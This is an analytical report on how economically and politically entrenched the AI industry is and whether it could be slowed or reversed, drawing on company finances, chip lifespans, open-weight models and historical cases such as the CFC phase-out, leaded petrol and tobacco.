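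Some customers seem to have moved. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames part of the slowdown on Claude models that users disliked and on a strong new model from OpenAI. Lower prices and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. People who change chatbots have little to relearn, unlike typists trained on QWERTY, because both Claude and ChatGPT take instructions in ordinary English. Connected software and stored company data still tie some customers to a supplier.

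Giving up AI altogether would be harder than changing supplier. A programmer who stopped using it would work more slowly, but a company that had stopped hiring junior programmers would have to recruit and train people before it could do without AI. User counts do not measure how many companies are in that position. A better measure would be how many kept paying after a large price rise, but competition has been pushing prices down, so no such rise has happened yet.

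### The state

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The following month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. These sums are small for the companies. The full $200 million would be about 1 per cent of Anthropic's quarterly revenue. The $1 offers were probably meant to get officials used to the products.

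The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can use a company's technology and still act against the company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ended its contracts. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the court rulings. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

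The Pentagon could give up one company's product because it had other AI suppliers, and it wanted fewer limits on how it used the technology. A government that wanted to slow every frontier developer could not replace one with another. The dispute is therefore good evidence that no single company is immune from government pressure, but weak evidence that officials would accept slower progress from all of them.

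Losing the government as a customer did Anthropic little visible commercial harm. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts its annualised revenue at about $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion by the start of June, while the company was fighting the government's actions in court. Private demand kept growing, so a government that wanted to slow Anthropic would need to do more than stop buying from it.

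### The cost of staying level

People who doubt that the industry is secure argue that it has to keep raising money. Railways and fibre-optic cables lasted for decades after the companies that built them failed. AI chips age much faster, so anyone who can interrupt new investment can shrink the industry without closing any data centres.

Suppose companies own $400 billion of chips, bought in equal amounts over the past five years, and each chip lasts five years. Every year, $80 billion worth goes out of use, so the companies must spend $80 billion a year to maintain their stock. If they stopped buying, they would have $240 billion of chips after two years and none after five. The annual bill would be $133 billion if chips lasted three years and $50 billion if they lasted eight.

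The timing changes if the industry has grown quickly. If companies bought $300 billion of those chips in the past two years, only $100 billion worth would go out of use over the next three years, and the other $300 billion would follow in the two years after that. An interruption in funding would then hardly reduce the available computing power at first, but would reduce it very fast if it lasted more than three years.

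As chips improve, an AI company can keep serving its existing customers for less money. If a dollar bought twice as much computing power every two and a half years, $20 billion of new chips could do the work of $80 billion of chips bought five years earlier. But a company that spent only $20 billion would fall behind a rival that spent $80 billion, so the amount it needs to spend to stay competitive depends on what its rivals spend.

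Evidence on how long chips last is mixed. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, whom the Bulletin cites, argues that chips lose their economic value within a few years because newer ones overtake them, and that they also wear out rapidly under heavy use. The claim about wear looks too strong. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times during 54 days of training on 16,384 chips. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would develop a fault each year, and most would run for five years without one. Many faults are also temporary.

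Company accounts suggest that servers last five or six years, but these estimates rest on managers' judgement, and assuming a longer life raises reported annual profits. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing so quickly, while Meta, which has similar equipment, lengthened its own estimate to five and a half. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in November 2025 that customers had fully booked its A100s, a design from 2020. CoreWeave has an interest in showing that old chips stay useful, but full bookings are better evidence of that than an accounting estimate.

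Shortages probably explain much of that demand. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it attributed mainly to compute bought at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. While computing power is that scarce, even old chips earn money. If demand fell, owners would switch off the oldest chips first, because they use more electricity for the same work. Five years is a reasonable estimate of a chip's useful life today, but it would be shorter in a slump, when companies would find it hardest to buy replacements.

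### Money spent and money expected

Money already spent on chips and buildings protects the existing industry because companies can't recover it by closing a data centre. An owner will keep a data centre running as long as it earns more than the cost of electricity, staff and repairs. Anthropic's customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. Kahn reports that the company spent $2.4 billion serving them in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Most of its computing bill went on research and future models.

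Future payments depend much more on growth. EconoTimes describes a filing that divides Anthropic's $900.9 billion into three periods, from which yearly averages can be calculated.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

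At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's bill. It would need about 70 per cent more revenue just to cover the average annual bill from late 2027 to 2030, without paying salaries or any other expenses. This supports the critics' view that the company's position depends on continued growth.

However, revenue growth of about 22 per cent a year would cover those payments on average, and revenue rose by 47 per cent in the third quarter alone. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at the first year's rate, and it has since added the money from its share offering. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company bases its purchases on a forecast that he expects to beat nine times out of ten.

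Shareholders need growth of much more than 22 per cent. Anyone who paid $97 for a share is counting on many years of rapid growth, and would probably lose money if growth slowed that much, even if Anthropic paid every supplier on time. A policy that slowed the company would therefore hurt shareholders long before it threatened the company's survival.

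## What would survive a financial crash or a ban?

When a technology company goes bankrupt, a new owner can keep its data centres running, and other people can go on using its published methods. Companies, infrastructure and knowledge therefore need to be assessed separately, especially since earlier investment busts damaged them to very different degrees.

### Earlier busts

AI investment is still a smaller share of the economy than British railway construction was in 1847, when railway companies spent about 7 per cent of national income on it. *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025) puts AI investment at about 1.2 per cent of American output in 2025. *No AI company is too big to fail* (Senator Schiff, 2026) forecasts nearly $1 trillion in 2026, which would equal about 3 per cent.

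Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles of new railway between 1844 and 1847, and companies never built about a third of it. The financial historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner found that railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. But over the same years, the network grew from about 2,400 miles to about 6,100, and passenger numbers roughly doubled. The trains kept running, often under larger companies that had absorbed smaller ones.

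More companies failed in the American telecoms crash of 2002. MacCarthy reports that half a million people lost their jobs, 23 companies went bankrupt and telecoms shares lost $2 trillion. WorldCom's bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time. It emerged in 2004 as MCI, and Verizon bought the company and its network two years later. Internet companies crashed too. The Nasdaq index fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, but the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005.

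AI's own funding collapses, known as AI winters, destroyed much more of the industry. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and public support shrank to a few universities. In the mid-1970s the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year grant to Carnegie Mellon University for speech recognition. Companies returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and sold expensive computers to run them. The market for those computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become good enough to replace them. In *The Brain Makers* (1994), H. P. Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been bought by the end of 1993.

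Knowledge of how to build neural networks survived the AI winters, when funding fell. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation, the method developers still use to adjust a model's weights. A few researchers kept working on it, and by the late 1990s banks were using one of their systems to read handwritten cheques. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards, and investors soon returned. The winters are good evidence that losing funding can slow AI for years, but it is unclear by how much, because computers were then too slow for neural networks to do much anyway.

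### Without investors' money

Some bubbles leave more behind than others. Doctorow (2023), in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, thinks cryptocurrency left almost nothing except some programmers with useful skills. AI would leave data centres, power lines, trained staff and models that people already pay to use, though the chips age quickly.

Even so, a crash could stop AI progress years before it interrupted service, because companies could use their training chips to serve existing users. MacCarthy cites an executive's estimate that training accounts for as much as 80 per cent of the demand for giant AI data centres. Suppose that 80 per cent of all AI chips train models and the rest serve users, and that each chip lasts five years, with equal numbers wearing out each year. If companies stopped both training models and buying chips, a fifth of the chips would still work after four years, just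 enough to serve the same users. If training took only half of the chips, there would be enough working chips to serve them for two and a half years.

A crash in the United States might not stop progress elsewhere. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China is less exposed, because its policy favours using AI in factories and public services over building frontier models for their own sake. That makes a Chinese financial crisis less likely, but also suggests that China would have less reason to take over the most expensive research. American companies with other profitable businesses, such as Google, could continue that research on a smaller scale.

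### Without legal permission

A ban is easier to enforce against companies that sell AI than against open-weight models that people have already copied. The best of these models are now close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched the leading open-weight model's score on a set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, which was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

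Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in the length of task they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months in hacking and computer defence. Open-weight models also do worse on some practical work. Mozilla reports that in a test of finding several facts in a very long text, one of Google's closed models scored 89 per cent and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 41 per cent. These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap is larger.

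Still, a ban on closed models would leave users with useful open-weight ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, processes 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March.

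In July 2026 the Trump administration revived a plan to ban Chinese AI models over cybersecurity fears, but Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. In November officials were discussing a much weaker rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Officials also wanted to avoid angering industry and Beijing, so the retreat doesn't prove that a ban was impossible to enforce.

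A ban could still greatly reduce use. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes half a byte, the weights fill about 550 gigabytes, far more than a home computer's memory. Most people would therefore need a company to run the model for them, and a government can fine that company or shut it down. Smaller models are harder to suppress. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single server scored ten points below. A determined person could keep a weaker model running at home, but a hospital or bank would probably obey the law.

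### Without the leading companies or their staff

If the leading closed developers disappeared, other companies could probably match today's best released models within months, because they are only months behind. They might need longer if part of their progress comes from distillation, since they would no longer have a stronger model to copy. Losing every company's expert staff would be more serious, because some of their knowledge may exist nowhere else.

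MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) developed this idea for nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenging the common view that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and often cannot put into words, such as riding a bicycle. If designers stopped work for about two generations and trained no successors, the physics textbooks would remain but much of the skill would be gone. A later team would have to partly reinvent the bomb, because they could not copy it from instructions alone.

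American scientists designed the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff, largely because practical problems were harder than they had looked. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in June 1945. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Some of that time went on producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skill doesn't explain all of it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

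An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory chose three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified information. They produced a credible design in about three years. However, they never had to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in manufacturing.

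MacKenzie and Spinardi accept three limits to their argument. People who know a bomb is possible will search for the method with more confidence than its inventors had. They can learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or in work with conventional explosives. And a crude weapon might need much less skill than the sophisticated ones governments have built.

The argument applies only weakly to AI models that already exist. A bomb decays and needs people who can judge whether it still works, but a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. Running it takes ordinary programming skill and a suitable computer. All of today's open-weight models would still be usable if every frontier researcher were gone.

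Building the next frontier model requires more knowledge that nobody has published. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Developers also have to work out why a training run is failing and what to change. When Meta trained OPT, which it released in 2022, the team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and it published its logbook. Readers can learn what the team did, but they would still need their own judgement to handle a fault that nobody recorded.

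But this knowledge is far more widespread than knowledge of bomb design. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced weapons designers, whereas companies in several countries now train models that are only months behind the frontier. Many more people practise related skills in universities and ordinary software companies. The ability to train large models would therefore disappear only if a ban covered most of the world for decades. After a shorter halt, developers might still need a year or two to relearn what they had lost.

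AI systems that can do AI research further weaken the uninvention argument, because their weights preserve some of the skill that would otherwise disappear with the staff. A new team could use an old model to write training code and work out why a run had failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with weapons designers suggest caution about relying on such a model. The designers insisted that their enormous simulation programs did not replace human judgement. During a three-year halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958, some came to trust their calculations too much, and a later test showed that they had badly underestimated how weapons aged. An AI system that can run new experiments could catch such errors, but it needs chips to do so. After a long ban, hardware would therefore be scarcer than skill, much as plutonium and enriched uranium are harder to obtain than knowledge of the bomb's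 physics.

Reversing AI development wouldn't require people to forget how to build it. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament means dismantling the materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons, and changing how people think about the weapons themselves. An essay on Common Dreams gives examples of ideas that people abandoned but still remember, such as Edward Teller's proposal to dig seaports by melting Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs. But few people wanted ports made that way, whereas AI is already widely used.

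The table sets out what would probably be left if AI lost each kind of support but kept the others.

| What disappears | Methods and open weights | Installed chips | Trained people | The next frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' money | Remain | Serve users for a few years | Many change jobs | Delayed, unless governments or profitable companies pay |
| Legal permission in one country | Remain, but businesses stop using them | Stand idle, move abroad or do other work | Some emigrate | Another country builds it |
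| Leading companies | Remain | Pass to new owners | Join rivals | Delayed by months |
| Expert staff everywhere | Remain, and people can still run the models | Remain | Newcomers must relearn the work | Delayed by a year or more |

### Public control or a bailout

A crash would also change who has power over the industry. *When the AI bubble bursts, humans will finally have their chance* (Behr, 2025) argues that it would let people outside the industry be heard on risk and regulation. This fits the theory of structural power, because companies that no longer bring investment have less to withhold. The writer Cory Doctorow goes further in an interview with Salon (2026), saying he wants to burst the bubble now and salvage what is useful. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that a crash could give the Democrats a lasting majority, but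 only if they refuse to rescue the companies.

Others expect governments to rescue AI companies. Bhardwaj, in *If the AI bubble does burst*, compares AI to the banks in 2008, whose rescue cost British taxpayers £23 billion, or about £700 each, and American taxpayers about $498 billion. He argues that AI companies could become too big to fail as schools, hospitals and courts come to depend on them. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told the Bulletin that the Federal Reserve would probably put huge amounts of cash into the financial system, mostly benefiting the rich. He thinks the resulting anger might produce "true populist movements", so a bailout could lead to the backlash Behr hopes for.

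The comparison with banks is currently weak. When a large bank fails, people can lose access to their money within hours. Customers of a failed AI company could move to a rival or an open-weight model, and most would lose little more than some time and money. The comparison would be stronger if a public service depended on one company's model and had no replacement ready. Governments could also let AI companies fail while protecting the banks and pension funds that had lent to them.

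West (2026) told a Senate committee in June that a bailout of AI companies was "arguably already underway", and the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists tax credits, direct investment and help with foreign sales. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and most of these measures subsidise a growing industry. They do show that the government favours AI companies, which makes a rescue more likely.

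According to *AI's First Bailout* (Vighi, 2026), Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value in November 2026, during the eleven days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in a national-security scandal. The board then brought Huang back, citing advice from senior government officials, and the shares rose 31 per cent in a day. Vighi calls this a bailout, although the government apparently spent no money. The episode suggests that officials will intervene quickly when the largest AI companies are in trouble.

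Politicians and executives have promised that there will be no rescue. Schiff wants Congress to rule one out now. The Revolving Door Project recalls that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in November 2025 that the industry might need a government "backstop". Chief executive Sam Altman denied wanting one and said of the company, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." Such promises are easy to make before a crisis. Schiff points out that Congress approved the 2008 bailout reluctantly, after officials had assured it that the trouble in mortgages would not spread.

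The industry could become more concentrated even without public money. MacCarthy expects that if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would take it over. Kshirsagar, whom the Bulletin cites on how long chips last, doubts that cheap second-hand chips would help newcomers, because the largest companies could still afford the latest ones. Verizon's purchase of WorldCom's old network is a precedent for such concentration.

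WorldCom's failure also gives Behr some support. Nine days after the company filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made executives personally answerable for their companies' accounts. The act dealt with the fraud behind the scandal but did not limit telecoms technology. Similarly, an AI crash would probably lead to rules on debt, disclosure and electricity bills. Limits on what AI models can do would be more likely if their supporters had a bill ready beforehand, or if a dangerous failure of the technology had helped cause the crash.

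### Which reversals are feasible

Withdrawing a closed product is technically easy, because the company controls the servers. Customers are a bigger obstacle. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. It removed the model again in February 2026, when few people still used it. Governments can also influence who has access to a model. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had started to decide which organisations could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

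Retiring a model usually means the company stops offering it but keeps the weights. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. The owner of a retired model can therefore bring it back at any time. Only deleting every copy would make the retirement permanent, but developers could still train another model with similar abilities.

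Halting frontier training is harder but feasible, because only a few companies train frontier models and they need huge data centres that are difficult to hide. The halt would last only as long as every capable developer obeyed it. It would be easier to undo than a crash, since the chips and staff would still be there.

Nobody can reliably remove a model's weights once other people have copied them. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its public copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, but other people had saved the files and put them back online. A government could stop companies from running such a model and make it harder to find, which would reduce its use, but it could not be sure that every copy was gone.

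## Have established industries been slowed or ended before, and how long did it take?

Governments have ended or greatly shrunk several industries that were far more established than AI is now. In the three clearest cases, use took between 18 and 56 years to halve after credible evidence of serious harm appeared. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, took 18 years, while leaded petrol and cigarettes took about three times as long. American nuclear power and supersonic airliners met opposition while companies were still building those industries. Human cloning and heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants would inherit, met opposition before any industry existed.

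| Case | First evidence of serious harm, or first serious concern | First binding national rule | Use halved, stopped growing or ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (spray cans, United States and Sweden) | 1992, production half its peak |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1924 for workers, 1965 for the public | 1973 | 1980, lead use less than half its mid-1970s level |
| Cigarettes (US) | 1950 | 1965 (warning labels) | 2004, smoking rate half its 1965 level |
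| Nuclear power (US) | 1957 | 1954 (licensing) | 1978, last reactor order for about 30 years |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1964 | 1973 | 1973, before regular service began |
| Human cloning | 1971 | 1990 (Germany, among the first) | Never began; no confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | 1982 | 1990 (Germany, among the first) | Never became an industry; three known births |

These dates fit the idea that entrenchment slows change, but the groups differ in other ways, such as public demand. Few people have ever wanted to clone themselves, whereas 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965. Comparing the established industries with one another is more informative, because all three had customers, factories and lobbyists when governments acted.

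The delays in reducing leaded petrol and smoking came at different stages, and they show that an early rule doesn't guarantee early results. American officials took 49 years after the first deaths to limit lead in petrol, but lead use then halved in about seven years. They required warnings on cigarettes sooner, 15 years after the main evidence appeared, but smoking took another 39 years to halve.

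### How DuPont came to support a ban on CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, helped pay for that research, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

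Companies that bought CFCs began to abandon them before the US government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. The US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) put emissions from spray cans at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a fall of 41 per cent before any federal rule. According to EarthSky's *Sweden went 1st in banning aerosol sprays on January 23, 1978*, Sweden was the first country to ban such sprays. But its ban took effect in June 1979, eight months after the American one.

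Neither rule covered refrigerators, foam or industrial cleaning, and those uses kept growing. AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production* is an industry dataset that omits some producers, notably in China, India and the Soviet Union. It shows output of the two main CFCs falling by 26 per cent between 1974 and 1982, then almost returning to its 1974 level by 1987. Output of a third CFC, which electronics companies used as a solvent, more than doubled between 1980 and 1987.

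In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its rules to these other uses. DuPont helped to set up a lobby group against the plan, but barely needed it, because new scientific reports lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2 and 4 per cent and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulating. DuPont then stopped funding its search for substitutes. It had found several, but they were too toxic or too expensive to sell while CFCs were legal. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont explained that it had favoured waiting partly because world production was not growing, though by 1986 production was growing again.

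British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers still disagreed about its cause, but the hole alarmed the public far more than a gradual decline had. In 1986, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would deplete ozone significantly under almost every assumption they tried. The company also expected strict American rules, and that September it announced its support for international limits.

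Money explains much of this change. The spray-can rules had left American producers with too many factories, so CFC prices had barely risen in a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. Customers could afford the increase. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute costing ten times as much would raise the refrigerator's price by only 3 per cent. An international rule would also bind European companies, which had gained sales when the United States acted alone.

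A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN Environment Programme, as saying the industry backed a treaty because its CFC patents had run out. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. Either way, the higher price of substitutes is enough to explain the decision to back a treaty.

In September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of certain CFCs to half its 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused to go beyond the treaty's cuts. Three weeks later the company called for a complete phase-out, because an international panel had found that ozone was already falling over populated parts of the United States and Europe. The Los Angeles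 Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* adds that three senators had recently reminded DuPont of its 1974 promise. DuPont, which had led the opposition, later lobbied for a stronger treaty (Smith 1998).

By 2000 reported CFC production had fallen 97 per cent from its 1988 peak. But according to Cooling Post, scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2013, and traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found illegal production. Emissions then dropped sharply, so governments could still enforce the ban three decades after agreeing on it.

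DuPont could also afford to change sides. Its CFC sales of $600 million a year were only about 2 per cent of its total sales. A ban on frontier AI would be much harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to accept, because they sell little else.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol was a new product when its dangers became public. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed carmakers to build more powerful ones. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell it. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil plant died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925.

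The US Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had about seven months to study the question. In January 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban, but recommended that the government keep investigating because harm might take longer to appear. Ethyl resumed sales, and the government left most of the later research to the industry. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, was the leading expert on the subject for about four decades. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a certain level.

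The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this view in *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965). He estimated that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as they naturally would. Counted from Patterson's paper instead of the workers' deaths, lead use took 15 years to halve, which is less time than CFC use took. Counting from the deaths seems fairer because the committee had recognised in 1926 that it couldn't rule out slow harm to the public, though it had much less evidence than Patterson did.

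Carmakers changed sides before the lead producers did. General Motors had helped found the leaded petrol business, but it no longer earned money from lead after it and Standard Oil sold Ethyl in 1962. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by 90 per cent. They planned to do this with catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead, so General Motors wanted unleaded petrol.

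In 1973 the EPA ordered large petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol and limited the lead allowed in other petrol. Ethyl and other producers sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the limits by five votes to four in 1976. By then, most new American cars needed unleaded petrol. If drivers replace a tenth of all cars each year, half the cars on the road will need unleaded petrol after five years. Lead use fell about that fast between 1975 and 1980.

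Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood had dropped by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, as lead use fell. This made the remaining lead in petrol harder to defend. The EPA cut the limit on it by more than 90 per cent in 1985 and 1986, and a ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. But Ethyl kept selling lead abroad, and Algeria, the last country to stop using leaded petrol in road vehicles, did so only in 2021, 25 years after the American ban.

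In both the CFC and leaded petrol cases, a large company came to benefit from regulation. DuPont could sell a more expensive substitute, and General Motors needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters. Public concern had created the threat of regulation both times, but progress was slow until the industry split.

### Why smoking fell more slowly

Cigarette companies had nothing as profitable to sell instead. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published studies linking smoking with lung cancer. American companies responded in 1954 with a newspaper advertisement promising to pay for research, then spent decades disputing the research findings. Congress required warning labels in 1965, but the same law stopped states from requiring stronger ones. Cigarette advertising on American television and radio ended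 in 1971.

Smokers were also addicted, so even those who believed the warnings found it hard to stop, whereas drivers who switched to unleaded petrol hardly noticed the difference.

Lawsuits helped much later. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years. By then the smoking rate had fallen from 42 to 24 per cent. The companies survived by charging their remaining customers more, immediately raising prices by about 45 cents a pack.

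### Industries stopped early

Nuclear power was an established industry in the United States by the 1970s, but utilities had not yet built most of the reactors they planned. A government study in 1957 had estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people. After 1978, American utilities ordered no reactors for about three decades, although they kept running the ones they had and completed many that were under construction. Nuclear power still supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity.

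*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, blames safety oversight for a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear reactors. It argues that higher costs led to fewer reactors, which in turn kept costs high. Companies usually learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it. If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of the number built, going from 10 reactors to 80 cuts them by about half. Stopping at 20 cuts them by only a fifth, which makes the next reactor harder to justify.

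Regulation was only part of the reason American utilities stopped ordering nuclear plants. Electricity demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis, then grew far more slowly. Interest rates also rose, which made plants that take many years to build more expensive. Orders had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so the accident cannot have started the decline.

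Supersonic airliners were even less established. In 1964 the American government flew jets over Oklahoma City to test reactions to sonic booms, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. Airlines had reserved more than 100 of Boeing's planned supersonic planes by 1971, when the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding despite the jobs at stake. There was still no American supersonic service to close down when civil supersonic flight over land was banned in 1973.

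The biologist James Watson warned in 1971 that human cloning might become possible, and Germany banned it in 1990, seven years before scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* quotes a writer who expected someone to clone a human anyway, although it would "probably happen secretly, at least the first time". No birth of a human clone has been confirmed since.

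Heritable gene editing shows that a rule can hold even after somebody breaks it. A US presidential commission discussed the dangers of inherited genetic changes in 1982. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twins. A third child with edited genes had been born by the time a court sentenced him to three years in prison the next year. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can usually have doctors screen embryos instead, so few need editing. Some investors still see a market, and a company called Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

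### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The availability of a profitable substitute probably explains more of the difference in speed than anything else. Whether AI has one depends on the rule. If a government limited only the training of stronger models, developers could keep selling the models they have, and most customers would barely notice at first. Sharpe also suggests specialised tools as substitutes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If the government banned general-purpose AI, customers would have no close replacement, and resistance would look more like the fight over cigarettes. Developers would still lose expected profits under either rule. For some of them to change position as DuPont did, they would have to expect a slower industry to be more profitable.

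Rules are easier to enforce in an industry with few producers, but those producers can also fight the rules more easily. CFCs had fewer than half a dozen major producers, so governments had few companies to persuade and inspect. Frontier AI also has few major producers, and Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, notes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that it also depends on chips from a very specific supply chain. However, a handful of companies also dominated the American cigarette market, and their small number helped them organise a common defence.

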